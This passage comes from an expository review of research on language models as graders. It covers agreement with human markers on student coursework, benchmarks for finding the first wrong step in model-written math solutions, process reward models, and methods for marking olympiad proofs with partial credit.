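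The tasks and rubrics explain part of the contrast. The linguistics students mostly had to recall or explain ideas from the course, and each answer could earn only zero, half or full marks. The medical students had to justify treatments. Jade and Yartsev found the best agreement on checklist items, such as naming four ways to deliver oxygen, but the intraclass correlation there was only 0.164. It was −0.255 on items that required judging how well the evidence supported a treatment. Most of the interpretation in a statistical answer resembles these harder items.

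Pooling the five quizzes also inflates the correlation of 0.98, because the average human mark ranged from 1.74 to 3.00 across quizzes. Pooling probably had the same effect for DeepSeek in the Leeds experiment. Within single quizzes, the correlation ranged from 0.62 to 0.97. The 55% exact agreement understates how closely the marks agreed, because it refers to totals over 10 to 16 answers. The average difference was 0.069 points, less than the smallest step on the scale. For comparison, *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) reports that two expert graders gave the same mark to only 32.3% of 65 mathematics answers.

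A wider spread in the experts' marks raises their correlation with a grader's marks, even if the grader is no more accurate. Suppose a grader's marks equal the experts' marks plus random errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the experts' marks have a standard deviation of 3, the correlation is 3/√(3² + 1²), or 0.95. If the experts' marks have a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation is 0.5/√(0.5² + 1²), or 0.45.

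Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three universities. A weighted average of the models' marks was off by 5.2 points out of 100 at both Cambridge and Nottingham, but the QWK was again higher where the human marks were more spread out. It was 0.607 at Cambridge, where the marks had a standard deviation of 9.0, and 0.420 at Nottingham, where the standard deviation was 7.0.

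At Manchester Metropolitan University, the third university, the average error was 8.3 points. The different mix of strong and weak work explained only about an eighth of the gap with Cambridge. The rest arose because the models were less accurate on work of the same grade. This could be due to the assignments, the students' writing or the human marking. The study cannot separate these possible causes.

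Agreement with human raters can also depend on how the model is prompted and supervised. In *LLM Raters of Writing and Reasoning*, GPT-4o scored school students' evaluations of scientific evidence and reached a kappa of 0.73 to 0.75 with human raters. When the researchers removed the context from the prompts and stopped human oversight, kappa fell to −0.05. Because they made both changes together, the result does not show which mattered more, or how well GPT-4o would have done with a good prompt but no oversight.

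### Too strict with good work, too generous with weak work

Corsi and colleagues found direct evidence that models compress the marking scale, giving weak work too many marks and strong work too few. This explains why the judges in the Leeds experiment seemed generous to wrong answers while models in these courses mostly marked below the instructors. Work that human markers had placed below 50 received an average of 11.6 points more from the models, and first-class work (70 or above) received 11.9 points less. When human marks for two assignments differed by 10 points, the models' marks differed by only 2.5 to 3 on average. A student with a human mark of 74 could expect about 62 from a model, a whole degree class lower.

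Some of this compression would appear with any second marker, because a very high mark is partly good luck and a second mark will tend to be lower. In UK psychology degrees, published correlations between first and second markers on compulsory units range from 0.47 to 0.93. Even at 0.47, a second human marker using the same spread of marks would reduce a 10-point difference to 4.7 points, so the models compressed the scale more than human inconsistency can explain.

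This pattern makes a model look strict in a course where most work is good. Byun and colleagues also had GPT-4o mark 14 project reports. For the results sections, teaching assistants gave an average of 1.96 out of 2 and GPT-4o gave 1.75. The teaching assistants' average was so close to the maximum that GPT-4o had almost no room to mark higher.

In other cases, models do mark strictly. In *When LLMs Help – and Hurt – Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants agreed on the quality of 87% of solutions, while the model agreed with the graduates on 67% and the undergraduates on 63%. It often marked students down for skipping steps the course allowed them to skip, and sometimes for using a different approach from the instructor's. On one late part of a problem, which built on earlier parts, it agreed with the assistants only a third of the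 time.

Telling a model to be less cautious does not reliably improve its marking. When Corsi and colleagues told models not to bunch marks in the middle, no model became more accurate. Supplying the full rubric did not help either, and it increased Gemini's average error by 1.26 points. Adding 3.9 points to each of Claude's marks reduced its error from 7.4 to 6.7, but stretching the marks to match the human spread brought the error back up to 7.6, because stretching also enlarges the random errors.

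### What classroom marks can and cannot reveal

Marking real student work involves problems that don't show up with typed, model-written answers. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, used GPT-4.1-mini to transcribe and mark handwritten calculus quizzes at the University of California, Irvine. About 88% of the transcriptions were good enough to mark. Nested fractions caused many of the failures. In under 2% of cases, the model silently corrected the student's mistake while transcribing it, which would give the student credit for the model's correction. The model also sometimes deducted points for untidy or unusual presentation after identifying the solution as valid.

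Yu and colleagues had the model mark harder quizzes with both a flexible rubric and a fixed one, and kept the higher mark. This came closer to the teaching assistants' marks than either rubric alone, which would be expected if each rubric missed some valid work. The model's marks did not affect students' grades. Most of these studies also compared marks after the fact, so they show little about how students respond when a model's mark counts.

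The human marks are also a weak standard. One expert did the marking in the medical course, and Byun and colleagues divided the answers between two assistants, so in both studies a disagreement could reflect one person's marking habits rather than the model's error. In the proof-based course, the assistants often disagreed because one had missed an error. If a model finds an error that the only human marker missed, the comparison counts the model as wrong.

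Graders can also give the same mark for different reasons. In the project reports that Byun and colleagues studied, a quarter of the assistants' deductions were for formatting, compared with 8% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o deducted more often for a lack of quantitative results. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of the writing, such as vocabulary and sentence complexity. Human marks were reliably associated with 5 of these features and the average of three models' marks with 20, although averaging reduces random error and so makes weak associations easier to detect. A grader that rewards good writing would be poorly suited to catching statistical errors, such as a misread p-value, in well-written work.

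Marks for separate criteria are more informative than totals. *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025) studied grading in a bioinformatics course. Models matched teaching assistants on an average of 85% to 90% of 61 rubric criteria, but had more trouble with hard questions, which often need long answers with equations. A criterion can cover several lines of reasoning, however, and none of these courses had expert labels for each step, so their marks cannot show whether a model that deducted the right number of points had found the right mistake.

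## Finding the wrong step in solutions written by models

Researchers test whether a model can find the wrong step in a solution by asking experts to label each step and comparing the model's labels with theirs. Language models wrote the solutions, and almost all of the tests use math problems, mostly from competitions.

### How process reward models and critics work

Developers usually build a process reward model from an ordinary language model. They replace the layer that predicts the next word with a small network that outputs a number at the end of each step. A high number means the step is probably sound. To find the first error, researchers choose a threshold and take the earliest step that scores below it. If four steps score 0.97, 0.91, 0.34 and 0.88 and the threshold is 0.5, they mark step 2 (counting from 0) as the first error. A higher threshold catches more errors but also flags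 more sound steps.

A critic model receives the problem, the numbered steps and an instruction to return the number of the first wrong step. It usually writes out its reasoning before it answers. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, the problem asks for a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208° but then applies the false rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ). The critic, QwQ-32B-Preview, tried θ = 30°, found that cos 150° is the negative of cos 30°, and identified the step that used the rule. A teacher can check this objection in a minute, whereas a process reward model would only have given the step a low score.

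### ProcessBench

ProcessBench, which Zheng and colleagues released in December 2024, made finding the first wrong step a standard test. It contains 3,400 solutions that 12 open models wrote to problems ranging from primary school to olympiad level. Three experts with doctoral-level training looked for the earliest wrong step in each solution. If they disagreed, up to two more experts joined until three gave the same answer. The researchers discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three experts agreed.

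Locating an error was hard even for these experts. On Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four problem sets, the first three experts agreed on 80% of the sound solutions kept in the test but only 48% of the flawed ones. ProcessBench therefore leaves out many of the disputed cases that a grader would meet in practice.

According to the labels, 3.5% of the correctly answered school problems (GSM8K) and 51.8% of the correctly answered Omni-MATH problems had a wrong step in the solution.

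At the time, critics did better than process reward models on balanced F1, which is high only if a grader handles both sound and flawed work well. The best existing process reward model averaged 42.1. As critics, GPT-4o scored 61.9 and o1-mini, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 87.9.

Weak graders can get part of their score by guessing, because errors tend to occur early. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) estimates that a rule using only a step's position could find the first error in 19% to 23% of flawed solutions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small grader, found it in 52% of flawed solutions to school problems but only 33% of flawed solutions to Omni-MATH problems.

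A mistake may also become visible only after several more steps. If a solver sets up the wrong equation in step 1 and gets a negative number of apples in step 4, a careless grader will name step 4 as the error. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) describes a method that separates the step where an error shows from the step where it began. With this method, one model located 68% of the errors on the school problems, up from 46%. Another model located no more errors than before, but it accepted 95% of sound solutions, up from 79%.

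### What the training labels measure

The early process reward models did badly partly because of their training labels. Expert labels are expensive, so developers often produce labels automatically. They cut a solution off after a given step, have a model finish it several times and count how often it reaches the right answer. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested a version that counted a step as correct if at least one of eight completions reached the right answer.

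This measures whether the solver can still reach the right answer, not whether the step is true. If 10% of completions recover from a wrong step, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, so the step will probably be labeled "correct". On a hard problem, a sound step can be labeled "wrong". If only 5% of completions from that step reach the answer, the chance that all eight fail is 0.95⁸, or 66%.

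The workbook student's misreading of the p-value would score particularly high. The student wrote it after making the right decision, so if that decision counts as the final answer, nearly every completion would end correctly.

Zhang and colleagues compared process reward models trained on three kinds of label. The table gives their balanced F1 on ProcessBench.

| Source of the labels | Training examples | School problems | Omni-MATH | Average of four sets |
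|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether completions succeed | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Another model's judgement | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Human experts | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Training on expert labels gave the best average score with less than a third of the data. Labels derived from completions worked best on school problems, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer. On Omni-MATH, the model trained on completion-based labels accepted only 54% of error-free solutions and located 12% of the errors.

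When the researchers used the same models to pick the best of eight solutions, the order changed. The model trained on completions picked a correct answer 65.9% of the time, and the one trained on expert labels 64.9%. This test checks only the final answer, so a model can do well by predicting which solutions will succeed, even if it accepts bad steps. Taking the most common of the eight answers did slightly better than either model, at 66.2%.

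One remedy was to keep only the examples where the completions and the other model's judgement agreed on where the error was. This left about 40% of the data and worked roughly as well on ProcessBench as using the other model's judgement on all the data. But the completions still depend on the final answer, as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) also points out, so they don't help with a proof or an interpretation that has no final answer to check.

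Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, address a different problem, which is that solvers sometimes correct their own mistakes. Their model estimates two probabilities for each step t: αₜ, that the step breaks sound reasoning, and βₜ, that it repairs faulty reasoning. If pₜ is the probability that the reasoning is sound after step t, then

pₜ = pₜ₋₁(1 − αₜ) + (1 − pₜ₋₁)βₜ

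For example, if pₜ₋₁ is 0.9, αₜ is 0.2 and βₜ is 0.5, the new probability is 0.72 + 0.05, or 0.77. The score can recover after a mistake, so it suits long reasoning in which the solver backtracks and makes repairs that first-error identification does not count.

### The right step for the wrong reason

A critic model can correctly identify the wrong step in a solution without identifying what is wrong with it. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the critic chose the same step as the experts in a problem about handshakes, but its correction led to 22 handshakes instead of the correct 12. ProcessBench would count this as a success.

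Tang and colleagues therefore gave credit only if the critic also supplied a correction that led to a valid solution. They also accepted an answer one step away from the experts' choice, because neighbouring steps can often contribute to the same error. These are o1-mini's scores under the original rule and the new one.

| Problems | Step only | Step and correction |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.2 | 88.0 |
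| MATH | 88.9 | 81.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 87.2 | 53.0 |
| Omni-MATH | 82.4 | 38.6 |

Lucky guesses do not explain all of the large fall on the two olympiad-level sets. The critic also had to solve the rest of the problem to earn credit, and a person can see why a step in an olympiad proof fails without being able to finish the proof.

Scoring the explanation itself avoids this. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) did so in *MR-Ben*, which has 5,975 solutions in subjects including medicine, logic, coding and mathematics. They counted a critic's explanation only if the critic had first named the right step. GPT-4-Turbo judged the explanations, however, so the results depend on another LLM grader. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tested models on whole proofs and also used a model to compare their reasons with experts' notes. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had a balanced F1 of only 65.1 when both the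 verdict and the reason had to be right. Scores were substantially higher when only the verdict counted.

### Hard2Verify

By 2025, the best models could write much stronger solutions than those in ProcessBench. In October 2025, Pandit, Xu and colleagues released *Hard2Verify*, which uses 80 recent problems from ten competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote its 200 solutions. Most of these (78.5%) answer open-ended questions, such as proofs, so a grader can seldom succeed by recognising a known answer.

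Fifty-two annotators, 35 of them with graduate degrees in mathematics or a related field, labelled all 1,860 steps. Each solution's first annotator spent an average of 90 minutes on it, and three rounds of review followed. The process took more than 500 hours. The annotators marked 1,080 steps correct and 780 wrong.

They marked strictly. A step was wrong if it used a theorem without meeting its conditions. A step that relied on an earlier error was also wrong, even if its own logic was valid. For example, if step 1 is 1 + 1 = 3 and step 2 adds 5 to get 8, both are wrong.

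Pandit and colleagues tested 29 graders. The table shows six of them.

| Grader | Correct steps passed | Wrong steps flagged | Balanced F1, all steps | Balanced F1, first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% | 83.1 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95% | 62% | 74.6 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 44% | 60.4 | 39.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% | 24.7 | 21.3 |
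| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 90% | 22% | 35.5 | 37.3 |

GPT-5 scored 16 points lower at finding the first error than at labeling individual steps. The published rates imply that 158 of the 200 solutions contained an error and that GPT-5 marked at least one step as wrong in 148 of those. When the researchers asked it for the first wrong step, it named the correct one in only 99.

The strict marking rule widens this gap. A flawed solution has about five wrong steps on average, and many are wrong only because they depend on an earlier one. A grader that misses the first error but flags the third still gets most of the credit for judging individual steps, but none for finding the first error.

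Scores also depended on the form of the question. When the researchers asked GPT-5 to label every step and took the first one it marked wrong, its first-error score rose from 69.7 to 75.7. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 52.5 to 62.8, but Seed-OSS-36B's fell from 45.2 to 33.6. Anyone using a critic to find errors should therefore try both forms on the model they plan to use.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B was the best process reward model at finding first errors, but its score fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 on this set. The lower score may come from a small sample. Its published rates match correct judgments on 10 of 18 sound solutions and 23 of 82 flawed ones, which suggests the researchers scored it on only half the set.

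The process reward model did poorly, but better than chance. A grader that called half the solutions correct at random and picked a random step as the error in each of the others would have a balanced F1 of only about 10. Pandit and colleagues describe the model's result as far below random guessing, but they assume that guessing would score 50. That baseline is right for yes-or-no labels, but too high for this task because the location of an error is much harder to guess.

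### What a low score hides

A balanced F1 of 24.7 might suggest that GPT-4.1 is wrong about most steps. Its balanced accuracy of 56.2 reveals more. If a is again the share of correct steps passed and b the share of wrong steps flagged, the unrounded scores give

(a + b)/2 = 0.5617, so a + b = 1.1234

2ab/(a + b) = 0.2466, so ab = 0.1385

The two rates are therefore the solutions of x² − 1.1234x + 0.1385 = 0, which are 0.98 and 0.14. The equation does not determine which rate is which, since a grader that flagged almost everything could have the same two scores. The published rates show that GPT-4.1 passed 98% of correct steps and flagged 14% of wrong ones.

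Pandit and colleagues found that, across the critics, as scores fell, the share of wrong steps flagged dropped towards zero and the share of correct steps passed rose towards 100%. Llama-3.3-70B, which had scored 58.0 on ProcessBench, located the first error in about 2 of the 158 flawed solutions. Approval from a grader like this is almost no evidence that a solution is correct, though its rare objections deserve attention.

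Seed-OSS-36B accepted some steps whose conclusions were broader than the argument supported. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved an equation at a single point and treated it as true everywhere. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 divided a proof into cases and left one out.

### How small error rates add up over many steps

If a grader wrongly flags 5% of correct steps and its false alarms are independent, it will flag about 40% of correct ten-step solutions. The chance that it passes all ten steps is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To flag only 5% of these solutions, it could wrongly flag only about one correct step in 200.

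Errors also compound across steps when a model solves a problem. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time gets all the steps of a ten-step solution right only 60% of the time. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps in Hard2Verify were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

False alarms on different steps are not independent. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 5.65% of correct steps. If these false alarms were independent, about 41% of correct nine-step solutions would contain at least one, but GPT-5 flagged only 6 of the 42 fully correct solutions (14%). Most of its false alarms must have been in solutions that also contained real errors, perhaps because GPT-5 and the annotators disagreed about where the errors began. The 41% calculation shows how false alarms can add up over many steps, but it doesn't reliably predict how often a model will flag a correct solution,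 so a tester should measure false alarms on whole solutions.

### Longer reasoning, repeated checks and newer models

When Pandit and colleagues raised gpt-oss-120B's reasoning effort from low to high, its balanced F1 on steps rose from 61.5 to 74.6. Sampling up to 16 quick judgements from the smaller gpt-oss-20B and taking a majority vote on each step made almost no difference. Pandit and colleagues suggest that a grader has to work through the steps in order, and that combining quick judgements cannot replace this.

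Later results suggest that the voting also contributed to the poor performance. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) had several models check the Hard2Verify solutions independently and then combined their findings. Majority voting did badly because the models seldom flagged exactly the same step. Suppose each of three independent checks has a 40% chance of catching an error. A majority catches it 35% of the time, which is worse than a single check, but at least one check catches it 78% of the time. However, acting on every flag would raise a false-alarm rate of 5% per check to 14% overall.

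Wang and colleagues also had the models discuss their findings before settling on a verdict. Three copies of gpt-oss-120B scored 82.3 together, compared with 69.3 for the best single copy. But in two of six panels, collecting all the flags did better than discussion, so most of the gain seems to come from checking several times.

They also tested newer models individually. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 73.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 71.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5. The prompt for these tests was different. It asked for a list of specific defects instead of a verdict on every step, and told the models to leave out vague complaints. The scores therefore do not show that Gemini became worse at checking after version 2.5. With the original prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 85.3, almost the same as GPT-5's 85.8. Of the steps that Claude Opus 4.6 flagged, 82% were wrong (its precision), but it found only 62.5%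 of the wrong steps (its recall). Developers have since released stronger models, for which these scores are only a rough guide.

In a further experiment, a panel checked 1,920 solutions by the model Nemotron 3 Super to problems from a 2026 American competition. It flagged 372 of the 384 solutions with wrong answers, but also 505 of the 1,536 with right answers. Without expert labels, it is unclear how many of those 505 had flawed reasoning and how many were false alarms. When the solver retried the flagged problems, it got 71.2% right if told only which steps were faulty and 76.2% if also told what was wrong and how serious it was.

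### Checking one's own work and checking versus solving

Three of the graders had also written the solutions, so Pandit and colleagues could see how models check their own work. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 93% of the correct steps in its own solutions but 85% of those in GPT-5's. It also caught the smallest share of errors in its own solutions.

Gemini probably caught the smallest share of errors in its own solutions because those errors were harder to detect, rather than because it has particular trouble with its own mistakes. GPT-5 also caught a smaller share of errors in Gemini's solutions than in the other models'. All three graders caught the largest share in Claude Sonnet 4's solutions.

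Pandit and colleagues also asked whether checking is easier than solving. For each problem, they compared the share of steps a model had written correctly with the share it later labelled correctly in its own solution. The second share was nearly always higher, which they take as a hopeful sign that a grader can be weaker than the solver it checks.

However, comparing a model's checking score with its solving score sets a low bar for checking. If 60% of a solution's steps are correct, a model that passes every step without reading it labels 60% of them correctly, so its checking score equals its solving score. Catching even one error without a false alarm then makes checking look easier than solving. A better comparison would test whether a model can find errors in solutions to problems that it cannot solve.

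Critics that were better at solving hard problems generally ranked higher on Hard2Verify, so checking probably requires some solving ability. But *AdvancedMathBench* found that models with stronger general reasoning were not always better at checking, so solving ability alone is not enough. This fits the earlier evidence that models often misjudge answers to problems they can solve.

### Pseudo-formalization

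Models are far better at checking short, self-contained steps. In *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026), GPT-5.5 judged 2,000 single steps of logical reasoning. It agreed with formal solvers, programs that check logic mechanically, on 99.7% of the steps where the solvers gave a definite verdict. Long proofs are harder because each step may depend on something established pages earlier.

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) try to turn the hard task into the easy one. Mathematicians can already write proofs in formal languages such as Lean, which a computer checks line by line, but translating research mathematics into them can take months or years. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, released in May 2026, they keep the structure of a formal proof but write it in ordinary language. The procedure has four stages:

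1. A model rewrites the proof as a set of blocks. Each block states its premises, its conclusion and the argument between them, and names the other blocks it uses. No block may depend on itself, even indirectly, which rules out circular arguments.
2. The model checks each block separately. It assumes that the blocks it uses are correct, but checks that the proof has met their conditions.
3. A further call to the model reviews the reported problems, drops trivial ones such as typing errors, and matches the rest to places in the original proof.
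4. The whole process runs several times, and an error reported in any run counts.

One olympiad solution shows why it helps to write an earlier result next to the argument that uses it. The solution proved that a set S cannot contain both a number d and −d. Much later, it treated this as meaning that all the nonzero numbers in S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. The model identified the difference when the earlier result and the later argument were side by side.

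Barkallah and colleagues compared pseudo-formalization with ordinary checking of the whole solution on Hard2Verify, using GPT-5.4 mini and eight runs for both. Each method found about 90% of the wrong steps, but pseudo-formalization mistakenly flagged 28% fewer correct steps per solution.

Another test used 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, in which expert referees had found 24 errors. The grader had to explain each error as well as locate it. With a single run of GPT-5.5, pseudo-formalization had a recall of 0.66 and a precision of 0.77, against 0.54 and 0.76 for ordinary checking. The gain in recall amounts to about three errors, so it needs confirmation on a larger set. GPT-5.5 also compiled the list of errors from the referees' reports and decided which complaints matched the list, so any errors it made in reading the reports could affect the scores.

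When translating a proof, the model may repair a gap or add an error that the solver never made. Barkallah and colleagues therefore have the model compare the two versions and correct any differences, and results were worse without this check. The method also needs many more model calls than a single reading does.

### Applying these results to statistics

In statistics, proofs like those in StatEval are the closest match to the solutions in Hard2Verify. The two errors that Seed-OSS-36B missed also have close counterparts in data analysis. An analyst who studies children at one school and draws a conclusion about all schools generalises too far in much the same way.

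The exact scores should not be expected to hold for statistical arguments, because these also depend on the study behind them and course markers may treat earlier errors differently. The student who miscalculated Cohen's d still received credit for interpreting it, but a grader following the Hard2Verify rule would mark the interpretation wrong too, penalising the student twice for one error.

Barkallah and colleagues expect their approach to work in the empirical sciences but have tested it only on mathematics. It might work on the workbook example. A block with the premise "the p-value is 0.03" and the conclusion "there is a 3% chance that the null hypothesis is true" has an obvious gap, because no premise gives the probability of the null hypothesis before the test. But if the student had also measured nineteen other outcomes and not reported them, every block could pass, because the translation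 would contain only what the student wrote.

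## Marking whole proofs as an expert would

A whole proof usually gets a single mark, so a grader has to find the flaws and judge how much of the argument depends on each. Ospanov and colleagues describe two flawed solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The first problem concerns the digits of nᵏ written in base 2n. One solution proves the claim for k digits but never shows that the number has no more than k. A reader could fix this gap in one line, and the solution loses 1 mark out of 7.

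The sixth problem asks for a proof that, under certain conditions, people can share a circle of cupcakes so that everyone is satisfied. One solution uses Hall's theorem, which says when it is possible to match every person with a different item. Some people need several cupcakes, so the items have to be groups of neighbouring cupcakes. The solution instead matches people with single cupcakes, and its later steps all rely on that matching, so it earns 0.

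A grader that found both errors would still mark one of these solutions badly if it treated the errors as equally serious.

### Right or wrong

The simplest mark for a proof is a verdict of right or wrong. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, had 13 judges label 5,062 proofs that six language models wrote for 1,010 competition problems. The judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the final stages of selection for it. Their instructions limited the number and kind of omissions a correct proof could contain. The judges accepted 43% of the proofs.

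Two judges marked about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of those. If each judge is wrong with probability p, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This gives p = 5%. The true rate is probably higher, because if an error is subtle enough for one judge to miss, the other may well miss it too, and the two then agree on the wrong verdict. Most of the disagreements arose because a judge missed an error, so clearer instructions could not have prevented them.

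On 292 proofs set aside for testing, GPT-5 matched the human labels 89.3% of the time, or 90.8% when the researchers took the majority of five verdicts. This is about as often as the human judges agreed with one another. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85.4%, or 88.1% with the majority of five. GPT-4.1 scored only 61.4%, less than it would have scored by rejecting every proof, because 64% of them were wrong.

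Three of the four models that judged both their own and other models' proofs did worst on their own. For example, o3 judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly, but at least 84.8% of the proofs from each of the other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 91.6% of o3's proofs correctly, so they were not hard for every judge. o3 seems to have had particular trouble with its own mistakes, although the Hard2Verify results did not suggest that models have this problem.

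Even verdicts this accurate were of limited use for choosing the best of several proofs. For each of a set of hard problems, o4-mini wrote eight proofs and then picked one. Picking by right/wrong verdicts or by marks from 0 to 7 raised its success rate from 26% to about 36%. Comparing the proofs in pairs, as in a tournament, raised it to 47%. A model can apparently often pick the better of two proofs even when it can't mark either one accurately.

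Cheaper models have since come fairly close to experts on pass/fail verdicts. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) tested several on ProofBench, a set of 435 model-written proofs of which experts had passed 94. The models' kappas with the experts ranged from 0.61 to 0.73 on ProofBench and from 0.60 to 0.72 on IMO-GradingBench, another collection of expert-marked proofs. The human judges in the Open Proof Corpus had a kappa of about 0.80 with one another, if the proofs that two judges marked were a typical sample.

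Combining several cheap judges lets a user choose which kind of mistake to reduce. The published rates imply that a panel deciding by majority passed 98 of the 435 proofs, 21 of them wrongly, and missed 17 of the 94 good proofs. When every judge had to approve, the panel passed 62 proofs, only 7 of them wrongly, but missed 39 good ones.

Such results also depend on the pass mark. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) at first counted only proofs with full marks on IMO-GradingBench as correct. Also accepting those with 6 out of 7 changed most models' balanced accuracy. The choice of pass mark is partly subjective, since a 6 usually means a complete proof with a small flaw.

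### Partial credit

Marks from 0 to 7 are much harder to get right. In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro read each proof once, list its errors and give a mark. One set of proofs came from the 2025 IMO and USA Mathematical Olympiad. The other contained 90 solutions that Gemini had written to problems shortlisted for earlier IMOs.

On the 2025 olympiads, Gemini's marks were off by 2.32 on average. Giving every proof the same middling mark would have produced an error of about 1.87. Gemini could tell complete proofs from incomplete ones, but it almost never gave less than 3, even to proofs that experts had given 0.

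The researchers then split the work into five stages:

1. The model sorts reference solutions from an online forum into groups that use similar approaches.
2. It finds the group closest to the proof it has to mark.
3. It breaks that approach into its main ideas and smaller steps.
4. It divides the seven marks among them, which produces a rubric for that problem.
5. It looks for errors in the proof and for contradictions with the reference solution, and then applies the rubric.

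The second stage deals with the difficulty of marking unusual proofs, which StatEval handles through a separate route. In one version of the workflow, the rubric gives marks for intermediate results, even if the proof reaches them in an unusual way.

| Method | Mean absolute error, 2025 olympiads | QWK, 2025 olympiads | Mean absolute error, IMO shortlist | QWK, IMO shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
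| Single pass | 2.32 | 0.36 | 1.76 | 0.43 |
| Reference solution, no rubric | 2.27 | 0.42 | 1.58 | 0.55 |
| Reference solution and basic rubric | 1.49 | 0.67 | 1.26 | 0.70 |
| Reference solution and milestone rubric | 1.26 | 0.73 | 1.20 | 0.71 |

On the 2025 olympiads, nearly all the improvement came with the rubric, although Gemini wrote it. The same stages could help grade statistical proofs, for which instructors often have a model answer but no detailed marking scheme.

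A reference solution made little difference to how accurately models judged proofs right or wrong. When Dekoninck and colleagues supplied one, GPT-5's accuracy went from 89.3% to 89.0% and o3's from 83.1% to 85.9%, and none of the changes was statistically significant. A strong model can often detect a gap by reading the proof. Assigning partial credit to an unfinished proof also requires estimating how much work remains, and Mahdavi and colleagues point out that a model may be unable to estimate this if it cannot complete the proof by the same approach.

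IMO-GradingBench, introduced in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), gives graders only the problem and the proof. The version of Gemini Deep Think that reached gold-medal standard at the IMO put 50.2% of proofs in the correct one of four mark bands (7, 4–6, 1–3 and 0). Its average error was about 1.3 marks out of 7 (18.4%).

The same paper reports much better results for an automatic grader that had reference solutions and marking guidelines, with its marks averaged over 30 problems. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) also found that automatic scores and blind expert scores were highly consistent on a 30-problem test. As with the chemistry traces, a grader can agree well with experts on average and still mark single proofs poorly.

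### Solutions with planted errors

To control what was wrong with each solution, Ospanov and colleagues took reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, picked a target mark at random and planted errors that would lower the solution to that mark. The most common errors were logical gaps (35% of the labels) and misapplied theorems (23%). The expert ceiling on the resulting 48 solutions was a QWK of 0.76 between two annotators.

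None of the models matched this, and all stayed below 0.70 even with a reference solution and the official-style marking scheme. With neither, the best model reached 0.53. On single attempts, even the most accurate models were off by about 1.4 marks on average, while the annotators differed by 0.6.

The test has only six problems, and a model that misunderstands one will probably misjudge several of its solutions, so the 48 results are not independent. If errors on solutions to the same problem had a correlation of 0.3, the usual correction would divide the sample size by 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.3, or 3.1, leaving the equivalent of about 15 independent solutions. That is enough to distinguish good graders from bad ones, but not a QWK of 0.64 from one of 0.66.

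### When the marking scheme makes a grader worse

On average, the extra material raised QWK by 0.06, but several models did better without it. This table gives their average QWK on single attempts.

| Model | With reference and marking scheme | Without |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
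| Qwen3-8B | 0.08 | 0.18 |

One solution to the cupcake problem deserved 0. Without the extra material, Kimi K2.5 listed six major faults, starting with the construction of the graph, and gave the solution an average score of 0.69 over 16 attempts. With the material, it called the construction viable and scored the solution 7 every time.

Ospanov and colleagues attribute this to the marking scheme, which describes what a correct proof contains. A wrong proof may name the same theorems in the same order, so a weak grader that looks for each item finds it. With the scheme, the grader is also more inclined to start from full marks for an item and deduct a little. A grader that has only the proof must decide whether the argument works. This explanation fits the written justifications, but the researchers drew it from selected cases and did not test it separately.

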